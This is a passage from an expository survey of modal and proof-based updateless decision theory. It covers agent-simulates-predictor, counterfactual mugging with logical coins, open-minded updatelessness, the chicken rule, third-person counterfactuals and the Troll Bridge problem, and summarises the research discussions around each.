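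Modal UDT fails against the same predictor because it lacks this equivalence. Its search is infinite, and PA can't reproduce an infinite search that fails.

The unfavourable version swaps the two searches. The predictor now looks through ZFC proofs up to length N, while the agent looks through all proofs in PA. Now the predictor is a finite computation that PA can reproduce, so the agent can prove what is in the opaque box:

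- If the opaque box is full, PA proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. It does not prove the same of one-boxing, since the agent would then act on a falsehood. The agent takes both boxes.
- If the opaque box is empty, PA proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000, and by the same reasoning proves nothing better of either action. The agent takes both boxes.

A short proof in ZFC covers both cases. The predictor finds this proof, concludes that the agent takes both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

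A commenter on the post observes that the agent's theory, PA, cannot prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, so two-boxing may be right. An agent with no grounds for trusting the predictor has no reason to expect a reward for one-boxing. The commenter still finds it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing leads to $0 and does not prove that it leads to $1,000,000, so the agent's own reasoning gives it no sign that the low estimate is suspect.

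### Giving way to an opponent one can predict

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game with the same structure but no boxes. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows only that UDT is a powerful predictor, reasons that it will foresee a 9 and choose its best response, and writes 9.

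PA can prove that the human writes 9, so it can also prove that the agent gets $1 by writing 1 and nothing by writing any other number. Proof-based UDT therefore writes 1. If the human had been less sure of the agent's predictive ability, the two might have split the money evenly. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that better prediction can hurt an agent in this way.

One reader objected that a properly updateless agent would refuse. If the agent were known to answer 9 with 5, which leaves both players with nothing, a human who understood this would not write 9. The reply was that an ideal agent should reason this way, but nobody had written an algorithm that does. In the proof-based version, the human's 9 is a theorem, and the agent cannot treat it as something its policy might have changed. The objection also requires the human to know the agent's policy. A human who writes 9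 out of stubbornness will do so against any agent, so no agent can get more than $1.

### Whether such problems are fair

The discussion under *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* is about what a decision theory can reasonably be blamed for. The post argues that this problem can't be defended the way Newcomb's problem usually is, on the grounds that the predictor's forecast depends only on what the agent decides and not on how. The predictor can forecast only agents below some level of complexity, so it may treat two agents that choose the same action differently because one of them thinks harder. A participant who had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems, one of them in provability logic, agreed that this problem fits none of them. He added that he had found no satisfactory class for ordinary programs without oracles.

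A commenter instead proposes calling a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. As he recalls, Gary Drescher devised "agent simulates predictor" as a simplified version of bargaining, with the number-picking game as the fuller version. The commenter also says that he invented that game himself and that Soares and Fallenstein mistakenly credit it to Slepnev. If some theory could handle such problems without doing worse elsewhere, the commenter sees no point in a definition of fairness that excuses failure on them. The post's author doubts that such a theory exists and suspects that any gain on these problems must come with a loss on others. The author also rejects the complaint that greater predictive power should never hurt, because other agents may have reason to act against a player for being too clever.

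The proving predictor in Newcomb's problem falls between the clear cases. It doesn't single out any decision theory by name, but it rewards one-boxing only if PA can prove that the agent one-boxes. A predictor limited to proofs could hardly do otherwise.

Another commenter defends the fairness of "agent simulates predictor" by imagining a long series of such games. In each game, the predictor and the agent have enough computing power to know what happened in all the earlier ones, and the predictor uses that record to predict the agent's choice. Whatever the agent's source code, the predictor eventually learns its policy, so only the policy affects the payoff. If an agent keeps taking one box, the predictor learns to fill the opaque box. The repeated game is fair because the predictor can learn from earlier games. In the single game, it has only the agent's program, which it lacks the computing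 power to run.

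## Counterfactual mugging with physical and logical coins

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's action on one side of Omega's coin determines its payoff on the other. A modal universe is a list of sentences, exactly one of which is true, and it contains no coin tosses. Representing the problem for modal UDT requires outcomes that each describe both sides of the coin and are ranked by expected value. Modal UDT pays when the problem is set up this way. If the coin is a mathematical fact, modal UDT refuses to pay, and people who work on updateless decision theory disagree about whether it should refuse.

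### Both sides of the coin in one outcome

Let A mean that the agent's policy is to pay if asked. On tails, the agent loses $100 exactly when A is true. On heads, Omega runs the agent to find out whether it would have paid on tails, so the agent receives $10,000 exactly when A is true. Four outcomes are conceivable:

| On heads | On tails | Expected value | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| receives $10,000 | keeps its $100 | $5,000 | A ∧ ¬A |
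| receives $10,000 | pays $100 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 | A |
| receives nothing | keeps its $100 | $0 | ¬A |
| receives nothing | pays $100 | −$50 | ¬A ∧ A |

These formulas are the same as those of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, and in the same order, except that paying replaces one-boxing. The ranks are therefore the same, and modal UDT settles on paying at rank 2.

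The encoding makes the agent updateless. If whoever wrote the universe had first taken into account that the coin landed tails, the outcomes would be $0 if ¬A and −$100 if A, and the same search would lead the agent to refuse. Modal logic is used only to link policy to outcome, here by proving that paying leads to $4,950. The probabilities affect only the order of the list. If the coin lands tails with probability p, paying is worth $10,000 × (1 − p) − $100 × p, which is positive while p is below about 0.99. Above that, the formulas in the universe stay the same, but "pays" and "refuses" swap places in the list and the agent refuses.

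A commenter under *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* describes a version without a coin. It has two world programs, each containing the other's source code. In one, the agent decides whether to give the predictor $10. In the other, the predictor decides whether to give the agent $100, depending on what the agent does in the first. By stipulation, the agent cares about both worlds equally, so it adds up the money and pays, for a total gain of $90.

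Exact expected values are often too hard to compute. In the comments under *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, one participant suggests searching instead for proofs of lower bounds, of the form "if I do this, the expected value is at least v". The participant also wants to use a prior over all programs as the universe. There are then infinitely many possible values, so the modal method no longer applies. The agent has to search for a limited time and take the action with the highest lower bound it has proved.

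### Several observations

One sentence was enough to describe this agent's policy because Omega asks only on tails. An agent that answers yes or no to each of k possible observations needs k sentences, which Slepnev's 2014 formulation allows. Each complete assignment of truth values to the sentences is a policy, so there are 2^k policies, and modal UDT treats each as one action, as it did for the absent-minded driver.

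The coordination game that exposed the flaw in UDT 1.0 shows why the search should cover whole policies. Let h mean that the agent answers "$20" on heads, and t that it answers "$20" on tails. The agent gets $20 if h ∧ t, $10 if ¬h ∧ ¬t, and nothing otherwise. The implication from h ∧ t to $20 is a tautology, so modal UDT gets $20 when it searches over all four policies.

Now give each observation its own copy of modal UDT, which chooses only its own answer. If both copies try the answers in the same order, PA proves that they act alike, and they get $20. Suppose instead that the heads copy tries "$20" first and the tails copy tries "$10" first:

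| Rank | Answer on heads | Answer on tails | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "$20" | "$10" | $0 |
| 1 | "$10" | "$20" | $0 |
| 2 | "$20" | "$10" | $0 |
| 3 | "$20" | "$10" | $0 |

By rank 2, each copy has tried both answers and received nothing for either. The first implication that still counts as provable for each copy is that its first-listed answer leads to $0, so it gives that answer at every later rank, and the copies never coordinate. This can't happen with a single search over policies.

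### A coin that arithmetic settles

Nesov's 2009 follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaces the coin in his original problem with the parity of the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks for $100. Had it been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would hand over the $100 if it were even.

Let C mean that the coin fell the agent's way, in this case that the digit is odd. C is a sentence of arithmetic, so it can appear in the universe's formulas, and the outcomes can be actual sums of money instead of expected values:

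- $10,000 if C ∧ A
- $0 if ¬A
- −$100 if ¬C ∧ A

PA can compute the digit, so it proves ¬C, and the first formula is equivalent to ⊥. Paying then costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so modal UDT refuses.

A short derivation covers every coin whose sentence C does not mention the agent. Suppose the agent tries paying before refusing.

1. The implication "refuse → $0" is a tautology, so the search never reaches −$100. The agent can pay only because of a proof of "pay → $10,000" or "pay → $0".
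2. It never pays because of "pay → $0". That implication is equivalent to ¬A, and if PA proved ¬A it would also prove "pay → $10,000", which comes earlier in the search.
3. So A ↔ □(A → (C ∧ A)), which simplifies to A ↔ □(A → C).
4. The recipe for fixed points replaces A with ⊤ inside the box, which gives A ↔ □C.

We can check the solution by substituting □C for A in line 3, which gives □C ↔ □(□C → C). The left side implies the right because C implies □C → C, and the right side implies the left by Löb's axiom.

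The agent therefore pays exactly when PA proves C, the statement that the coin fell in its favor. If the coin fell against it, C is false, so PA does not prove C and the agent refuses. An agent that tries refusing first has a different formula but also refuses in that case. It would pay only if PA proved that paying leads to $10,000, and PA does not prove false statements.

### A coin that PA leaves open

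One might expect the agent to behave differently if PA could not determine how the coin fell. Let C be □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent. PA proves neither this statement nor its negation. By the formula above, "the agent pays" is equivalent to □□⊥, which means that PA proves its own inconsistency. That is false, so the agent refuses. The ranks confirm it:

| Rank | Coin | pay → $10,000 | refuse → $10,000 | pay → $0 | refuse → $0 | Action | Outcome |
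|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | yes | yes | yes | yes | pay | $10,000 |
| 1 | tails | yes | yes | no | yes | pay | −$100 |
| 2 | tails | no | yes | no | yes | refuse | $0 |
| 3 | tails | no | no | no | yes | refuse | $0 |

The sentence □⊥ is true only at rank 0, so the coin shows heads there and tails at every other rank. The agent pays at ranks 0 and 1, where □□⊥ is true, and refuses from rank 2 on, where it is false.

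PA can't settle this coin, but the agent doesn't weigh the two sides. A sentence is either provable or not, so an unproved C gives the agent no reason to pay, however plausible C may be. □⊥ is also a poor stand-in for a fair coin, since nobody who relies on PA thinks it is as likely to be inconsistent as consistent. GL offers no better one, because for each sentence without variables, some PA+ℓ settles it.

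Refusing is correct by the optimality theorem's standard. The action variable occurs only outside boxes (□⊥ doesn't contain it), so the problem is provably extensional. The true map assigns −$100 to paying and $0 to refusing, so no agent can do better than $0.

The opposite coin, ¬□⊥, landed in the agent's favor, but PA cannot prove ¬□⊥. An agent that tries paying first also refuses here, because □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, and it misses the $10,000. If the same agent searches in PA+1, it can prove ¬□⊥, so it adopts the policy of paying and collects the money. The stronger axiom helps because it lets the agent prove how the coin landed, but an updateless agent is supposed to set aside that kind of information.

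Modal UDT is updateless about observations but not about logic. Its policy takes observations as input, but it evaluates every policy using what PA proves. Slepnev remarked that PA is "updateful" because it can be used to find out which sentences are true. He suspects that updateless reasoning can't be built on PA, just as it can't be built on probabilities, and that something may have to replace first-order logic, though he has no idea what.

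### What Omega has to simulate

The encoding with C favors the agent because Omega looks at A, the agent's actual policy. An agent that has proved the digit odd loses nothing by adopting the policy of paying, since Omega will never ask it to pay. Modal UDT therefore collects $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses nothing if it is even, which is better than paying in both cases.

Nesov's stricter Omega finds the part of the agent's program that computes the digit's parity, replaces the result with the opposite value, and runs the altered program. If the digit is odd, Omega runs modal UDT with the parity set to "even", sees that modal UDT refuses to pay, and gives it nothing. Modal UDT therefore gets $0 whatever the digit is, while an agent that always pays gets $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

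A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if an even digit were odd, because the answer depends on how Omega alters the program. An agent that knew Omega's method would rewrite its own code so that the alteration produced "pays". The commenter concluded that if such problems count, no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent, meaning that none would always choose to keep itself unchanged. The objection does not apply when Omega only asks what the agent would do if told that the digit was even, since Omega can answer that by running the program on that input.

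The same commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if the coin were the parity of the number 0. Nesov replied that the cases differ in degree. Omega can change the 10,000th digit of pi without affecting much else the agent knows, whereas the parity of a small number is involved in almost everything the agent knows about arithmetic.

Another reply is that an agent facing Nesov's Omega can't be sure its calculation is genuine. If the calculation returns "even", the digit may be even, or Omega may have planted the answer, so the agent should act as if it didn't know whether the digit is even. Modal UDT can't represent this doubt, because it treats every theorem of PA as true.

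The discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* produced a rule for Omega that involves no altered code. If the digit is in fact odd, "the digit is even" implies both that the agent pays and that it doesn't, and Omega believes whichever implication has the shorter proof. A critic asked why an agent should lose money merely because the digit has a very short proof. The answer was that such a digit makes a bad coin, because even a causal agent could have worked it out in advance and would not have committed itself to paying.

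In another version, Omega never considers an impossible world, because it makes its prediction before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose nobody can yet compute anything about the parity of some distant digit of pi, but everybody will be able to compute it later. Omega now estimates the probability p that the agent will pay $1 if the digit is odd. Later, if the digit is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability p, and if it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay $1. If even and odd are equally likely, an agent that Omega correctly expects to pay gains $4.50 on average, so the best policy is to pay.

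### The case for paying

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives the main argument for paying on a logical coin, which treats making a commitment as writing a program. An AI has to write a successor that will face Omega's offer. The AI cannot compute the millionth digit of pi, but the successor will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers both outcomes equally likely, it accepts the bet, so it writes a successor that pays even when the successor has a proof that the digit is even.

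To make the same choice itself once it can compute the digit, the AI must keep using its earlier probabilities, so it needs a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical statements. The post describes this result as startling, because the digit may be as obvious to the later AI as 2 + 2 = 4. The argument assumes that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one, a standard that Demski also applies in *Understanding Trust*.

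This argument doesn't apply to modal UDT on any coin that PA can settle, because modal UDT has a halting oracle and so knows the digit from the start. If it had to write a successor, it would write one that refuses to pay, and it would still agree with that decision later. The conflict arises only for agents that learn mathematics over time, as every real agent does.

One commenter under the same post thinks the agent should not pay. In standard UDT, the agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds and learns from an observation only where in that collection it is. From a mathematical discovery, it learns what those worlds are like, or whether they exist. This gives it a reason to revise its original evaluation of policies, which used a mistaken description of the worlds. It has no such reason when it sees a coin land. Another commenter sees no such difference, arguing that if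 a safe holds an unknown object and its combination is the solution to a mathematical problem, not knowing the object feels exactly like not knowing the solution.

To decide whether to pay, the agent also needs a probability, and a mathematical fact doesn't come with one. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* uses the first digit of 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), which is 2, as the coin. Omega asks for $10 because the digit is even, and would have paid $9 if it had been odd. If p is the probability that the digit is even, paying is worth $9 × (1 − p) − $10 × p, which is positive only when p is below about 0.474. If p is 0.5, the agent should refuse, since it would lose 50 cents on average. But the first digits of such numbers tend to follow Benford's law, under which small digits are more common and the first digit is even 39.11 per cent of the time. With that probability, paying is worth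 about $1.57.

A commenter adds that the odds should reflect how Omega might have chosen its coin. If Omega might equally well have used a digit of pi, which is even half the time, p rises. By the same calculation, the agent should refuse once it thinks Omega was more than about 76 per cent likely to use a digit of pi.

The post accepts equal weights when the problem stipulates them, but leaves open where they would otherwise come from. One could make modal UDT pay on a logical coin by giving each parity a weight of one half and using the encoding for a physical coin. Whoever specifies the universe would then be supplying the logical prior, and PA would play no part in setting it.

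### Open-minded updatelessness

Some doubts concern the demand for consistency itself. *Two types of updatelessness* distinguishes updatelessness that is all upside from the mixed kind in counterfactual mugging, where the agent accepts a loss in one case for a gain in another. It suggests that the mixed kind fails under logical uncertainty, because an agent should ignore enough logic to pay Omega, but not all of it. Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) uses UDT as a case study for the claim that extreme consistency can conflict with learning.

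Abram Demski illustrates this conflict with a thought experiment in which Omega returns every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. If the first payment was worth making, so is every later one, and UDT keeps paying. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if the coin is a digit of pi.

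In his second example, the agent's prior gives a 50 per cent chance to a world run by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy elsewhere is to update. A UDT agent will then refuse to pay Omega on Earth, even after it has seen that it lives on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior contains many such worlds.

Demski's compromise, open-minded updatelessness, lets the agent revise the prior it is updateless about. Let P_n be the agent's prior after it has updated on everything it observed up to time n. In one version, the agent follows UDT at time t with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit but lags behind t. The agent pays when Omega has just tossed a coin, because the prior it is using does not yet include the result. It eventually stops paying for any one toss, because the prior comes to include that result.

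Another version treats the coin's two sides as bargainers. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will come five times, and the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth on the two sides. If it pays k times, the product is

(500 − 100k) × (500 + 10,000k).

This is 6,150,000 for k = 2, 6,100,000 for k = 3, and lower for every other k, so the agent pays twice. An agent that maximized expected value would pay all five times. Demski offers this as a toy analysis, since the side that pays gets nothing from the bargain and so has no reason to join it.

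One reader replied that there is nothing wrong with paying every week, since the repeated offer is like a single one paid in instalments. Another pointed out that an agent that updates can also start with a bad prior, such as one in which a god rewards people after death for not eating apples. A sensible prior would give such gods and lizards little weight. Demski answered that UDT has this problem in addition to its own. A third reader noted that the lizards matter only if they outweigh the imaginary creatures that reward the opposite behavior. Demski accepted that he had overstated how often UDT would fail to learn.

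Another exchange was about whether UDT can learn what to value. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and puppies are worth nothing. In the other, puppies are worth 90 and rainbows nothing. Finding out which world it is and acting accordingly is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50, so ordinary UDT learns.

Demski replied that the two sets of values may be "nosy neighbors", which give equal weight to what happens in the other world. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, which is more than 95, so the agent makes rainbows whatever it observes. Such values are possible because every world contains the facts of arithmetic, some of those facts describe computations that model the other world, and a utility function can refer to them.

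Demski also considers the objection that UDT departs from the best action in its actual situation only when it has a good reason, and that an open-minded agent would ignore this reason. He answers that the reason is only as good as the prior, and that people are still working out which prior they endorse.

### Updating on computations only

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* extends the dispute to bargaining between agents. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but thinks the difficulty is deciding beforehand which actions should depend on which information. More dependence lets an agent respond better to what it learns, but also lets others exploit it. No rule settles this trade-off independently of the agent's prior, so updateless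 agents with different priors may commit to incompatible policies. In Soto's view, open-minded updatelessness is a search for partial commitments that look safer, and it does not remove the trade-off.

A commenter under Soto's post proposes that an agent should, like modal UDT, update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it still cooperates in the versions of Newcomb's problem that are likely to arise in practice. It would do badly in a world full of logical counterfactual muggings, but the commenter expects these to be rare. If they do occur, the agent could commit itself by other means, such as building another agent.

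Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between truths of logic and truths of experience, citing Quine's argument against one. The commenter replies that a prior over universes and a channel for observations are enough to define the line. In modal UDT the line is exact, because observations are inputs to the policy and everything else depends on what PA can prove.

Soto's other objections also apply to modal UDT. Other agents may keep the advantages of committing before they have worked out the logical facts. Even if Omega never appears, bargaining can produce situations with the same structure, in which one side gains by making a demand before it has calculated how the other will respond. And an agent that plans to commit by other means has to do so early, when it has thought about very little, so the commitment may be a bad one. The commenter accepts the loss, because they think being updateless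 about logic leads to such a mess that a theory which fails some of these tests is the better choice. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* leaves open whether UDT is on the right track at all.

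## Whether a proved implication is a good counterfactual

In modal UDT, "if I took action a, outcome o would follow" means "PA proves that a implies o". *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* proposes this as a notion of causality for settings such as arithmetic, where no sentence causes another to be true in the ordinary sense. This interpretation leads to good choices in simple problems, but in some others PA proves an implication about an untaken action that looks plainly wrong as a counterfactual, and the agent acts on it.

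The agent is deterministic, so "the agent takes action a" is a false mathematical statement for every action except one. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible, and the orthodox account counts all of them as true. Jenny (2018) argues against this in *Counterpossibles in Science*, using examples from computability theory. For example, no algorithm can decide which formulas of first-order logic are valid. If one could, the halting problem would also be decidable, but it is false that the truths of arithmetic would be too. Proved implications don't capture this difference, since a theory that refutes an antecedent proves that the antecedent implies everything. A proved implication is therefore informative about an untaken action only if the theory can't prove that the agent doesn't take it.

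### The chicken rule

Slepnev's 2011 agent follows the chicken rule, which makes it take any action that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves it won't take. So if PA is sound, it never proves that the agent won't take a particular action. For every action a, there is therefore a model of PA (a structure in which all its axioms hold) where the agent takes a. "PA proves that a implies o" means that o occurs in every model where the agent takes a.

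The rule repairs Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which took $5 because it had proved that taking the $10 would yield nothing. Give that agent two extra steps at the start. It takes the ten if PA proves that it takes the five, and otherwise takes the five if PA proves that it takes the ten. With f for "the agent takes the five", its definition changes from f ↔ □f to

f ↔ ¬□f ∧ □¬f.

At rank 0 everything counts as provable, so the agent takes the ten. At rank 1 it takes the five, because □¬f still holds there and □f does not. From rank 2 on neither holds, and the agent takes the ten by default. The spurious claim that the ten yields nothing is false at rank 0, where the agent takes the ten and gets $10.

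A commenter on the 2011 agent first thought that the rule solved the general problem of counterfactuals, since it yields a consistent theory of the consequences of every action. The commenter later found it less interesting, because replacing the agent with an equivalent program that can't be analyzed in PA has much the same effect. The rule prevents PA from proving which action the agent will take, but that doesn't show that PA's remaining theorems describe what would happen. However, Benson-Tilsen concludes in *UDT with Known Search Order* that for simple agents that search for proofs in a simple order and know that order, only playing chicken guarantees that they act optimally.

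Modal UDT has the chicken rule built into its search, but evidential agents may need it as a separate step. A commenter on the modal version points out that an agent with probabilities over logical theories has to condition on each of its actions, and that if it can prove which one it will take, conditioning on the others means dividing by zero. The chicken rule prevents this by keeping the probability of every action positive.

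Someone may also learn the agent's choice by observation instead of proof. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* imagines an agent in the 5-and-10 problem that always pictures a number just before choosing it. A brain scan can then show that the agent is about to take the five, even if PA can't prove that it will.

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor reinvented the rule in a form that needs no halting oracle. For each action s, the program searches PA proofs in order of length, starting with the shortest, until it finds one that s leads to some utility. If it first finds a proof that it doesn't take s, it takes s immediately. Suppose the shortest proof of a utility for s has length n. Then PA has no proof of length n or less that the program doesn't take s. If it had one, the program would take s after a finite computation, and PA could reproduce that computation to prove that the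 program takes s, so PA would be inconsistent. A spurious proof that relies on ruling out s must therefore be longer than the sensible one, and the program can widen the gap by searching a further hundred steps.

Nesov replied that this was the chicken rule of 2011, that provability logic had made it unnecessary, and that the result without an oracle follows from the version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. The author acknowledged the precedent. The proposal still adds a simple bound on proof length, and it assumes only that PA is consistent, whereas the argument for the oracle version assumes that PA is sound. Its author also noted a drawback of using implication. The program's name is a definition inside mathematics, so assuming a false output for it can distort any branch of mathematics that mentions the program.

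### Judging an agent from outside

An agent uses a first-person counterfactual when it asks what would happen if it took an action it is considering. An observer uses a third-person counterfactual when asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Soares tried to derive third-person counterfactuals from first-person ones by running UDT's search on behalf of another agent. He and Fallenstein give an example of how this can go wrong. The actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a program that always outputs Low. PA proves that this agent doesn't choose Med, so it also proves that if the agent chooses Med, it gets 3. The search may then recommend Med.

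Fallenstein's definition in *Third-person counterfactuals* avoids this by adding a condition. Action i leads to outcome j if PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ and does not prove ¬Aᵢ. For each action there are three possibilities:

- PA does not rule out the action and proves that it implies a particular outcome. The action then leads to that outcome.
- PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action. There are "not enough counterfactuals", because no model of PA contains the action.
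- PA does not rule out the action but proves no outcome for it. The counterfactuals are "ambiguous", because the outcome differs between models.

The program that always outputs Low has too few counterfactuals about High and Med, so the definition gives no answer instead of a wrong one. Fallenstein considers this reasonable. When a universe is just a formula built from ⊤ and ⊥, nothing shows which of those symbols are calls to the agent, so there is no fact about what to change.

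If every action leads to some outcome, Fallenstein calls the agent and its universe "fully informative". Modal UDT then takes the action that leads to the best outcome, because its search reaches that implication before any with a worse outcome. By this standard, modal UDT makes no mistake on its own evil problem.

### An action that occurs only where PA fails

Fallenstein then found a problem where the definition gives an answer for every action and one of the answers seems wrong. It is a variant of the 5-and-10 problem. Taking the five always pays $5. Taking the ten pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, in which case it pays nothing. With t for "the agent takes the ten", the outcomes are:

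- $10 if t ∧ ¬□¬t
- $5 if ¬t
- $0 if t ∧ □¬t

In reality the penalty can never apply, because PA doesn't prove that an agent avoids an action it takes. A program that always takes the ten gets $10. Modal UDT takes the five:

| Rank | ten → $10 | five → $10 | ten → $5 | five → $5 | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | ten | $0 |
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes | five | $5 |
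| 2 | no | no | no | yes | five | $5 |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes | five | $5 |

The agent takes the ten only at rank 0, where PA is inconsistent and so proves that the agent doesn't take it. The penalty therefore applies, and the agent gets $0. Since the agent doesn't take the ten at any other rank, no rank is a counterexample to the claim that taking the ten leads to $0, and PA proves it.

Fallenstein's proof uses Löb's theorem on the statement t → □¬t:

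1. Suppose PA proves t → □¬t. Then it proves that taking the ten leads to $0.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes the ten. Its search stops at "five → $5" at the latest, so it must have found a proof that the ten leads to $10 or to $5.
3. PA has then proved two different outcomes for the ten, so it proves ¬t.
4. So □(t → □¬t) implies t → □¬t, and by Löb's theorem PA proves t → □¬t.

This problem comes from playing chicken. The rule ensures that the agent takes the untaken action in some model of PA, but perhaps only in models where PA "proves" that the agent avoids the action and the agent takes it for that reason. If the universe treats such cases differently, those models are a bad guide to what would really happen if the agent took the action.

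Stronger axioms help only if the agent happens to try the actions in the right order. By the same method, an agent that searches in PA+1 and tries the ten first gets $10, because at rank 1 it still takes the ten and no longer pays the penalty. An agent that tries the five first gets $5 in every PA+ℓ. The optimality theorem doesn't apply, because the agent's action appears inside a box in the universe's formulas. If the penalty were changed to depend on what PA+ℓ proves, the agent that tries the ten first would fail again.

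Every modal theory fails on some problem. Fallenstein's complaint about the problem with the penalty is that nothing signals the failure. In another problem, action 1 earns the better outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 earns it otherwise. If modal UDT tries action 1 first, it ends up taking action 2 and gets the worse outcome. But PA can't prove what action 1 leads to, so an observer using the definition knows not to rely on it. In the problem with the penalty, the definition assigns an outcome to each action, and the agent's choice is optimal by that definition.

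A commenter on *Third-person counterfactuals* suggested that an action should count as leading to an outcome if some true extra axiom φ proves the implication without ruling out the action. This doesn't fix the case in the table, because any φ that excludes rank 0 also proves that the agent doesn't take the ten.

### Troll Bridge

The best-known problem of this kind adds a story. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Under the bridge lives a troll, who blows it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason, such as unsound logic. Demski, who presents the problem in *Troll Bridge*, credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and, less certainly, the story to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. In the logical version, the agent's utility U is

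- +10 if it crosses and PA is consistent,
- 0 if it doesn't cross,
- −10 if it crosses and PA is inconsistent.

The agent takes the action with the highest provable utility, trying "cross" first. Let c mean that it crosses, and let B be the statement c → U = −10. PA proves B as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves B, and suppose c.
2. The agent can always prove that not crossing yields 0. So if it crosses, it has found a proof that crossing yields +10 or 0.
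3. This proof and the proof of B give crossing two different utilities, so PA proves ¬c.
4. From ¬c, PA also proves that crossing yields +10. PA can verify that this proof exists. Since it is the first thing the agent looks for, PA also proves c.
5. PA has proved both c and ¬c, so it is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that □B → B. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

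The agent therefore concludes that crossing would destroy the bridge, and it wades through the stream. Checking the ranks gives the same result, because the agent crosses only at rank 0. A commenter noticed that Demski's wording applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The proof here avoids this problem by proving □B → B first.

The problem began as an abstract example, without a troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. That conjecture concerned trusting an implication about an untaken action if its proof is short enough. The post derives the same kind of conclusion from Gödel's second theorem. In terms of the bridge, suppose we add to PA the negation of B, which says that the agent crosses and the bridge holds. Within this extended theory, PA is consistent, because otherwise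 the bridge would not have held, and the agent has proved that crossing yields +10. PA can verify this, so it proves that the agent crosses and gets +10. Since PA is consistent, it can't also prove B. The extended theory therefore proves that PA together with the negation of B is consistent. But that is the extended theory itself, so it has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves B.

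Demski objects to the agent's certainty about what would happen if it crossed the bridge. It ought to be unsure, but it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to its staying off the bridge, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its logic is consistent.

In a probabilistic version, the agent's choice is wrong as well. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses, which is the chicken rule. If its probability of not crossing is 0, it stays. Otherwise it maximizes expected utility, and stays if the options tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Now suppose the agent can prove B and crosses. It assigns crossing an expected utility of −10, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up.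 Löb's theorem again gives B, and the agent stays.

The agent refuses to cross however small the loss from an explosion would be. If the loss were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile unless the agent was almost certain that its logic was broken. But the agent doesn't weigh that risk, because it has a proof that crossing would lead to an explosion.

Demski compares this to the "smoking lesion", a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In that problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and the evidential agent gives up smoking although smoking is harmless. In both cases the agent treats its action as evidence of a defect. Proof-based agents do this because they add "I take action a" to what they know and derive what follows, as if they had observed the action.

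Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. Demski says the problem extends to agents based on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it finds proofs. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing. He leaves out this derivation, and a commenter elsewhere doubted that it works without careful treatment of how Löb's theorem applies. An agent that learns only from rewards and proves nothing about itself isn't vulnerable in the same way, and it keeps crossing if it starts out optimistic.

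### Whether the agent's verdict is acceptable

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the argument depends too much on the agent's code. One pointed out that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default. The order in which the agent tries actions also matters. An agent that tries staying first stays at rank 0. At rank 1, where PA is consistent, it crosses and gets +10, so at higher ranks it has a proof that crossing is safe. An agent that searches in PA+1 also crosses, whichever action it tries first. This is expected from the optimality theorem, because PA's consistency doesn't depend on the agent and the problem is therefore provably extensional.

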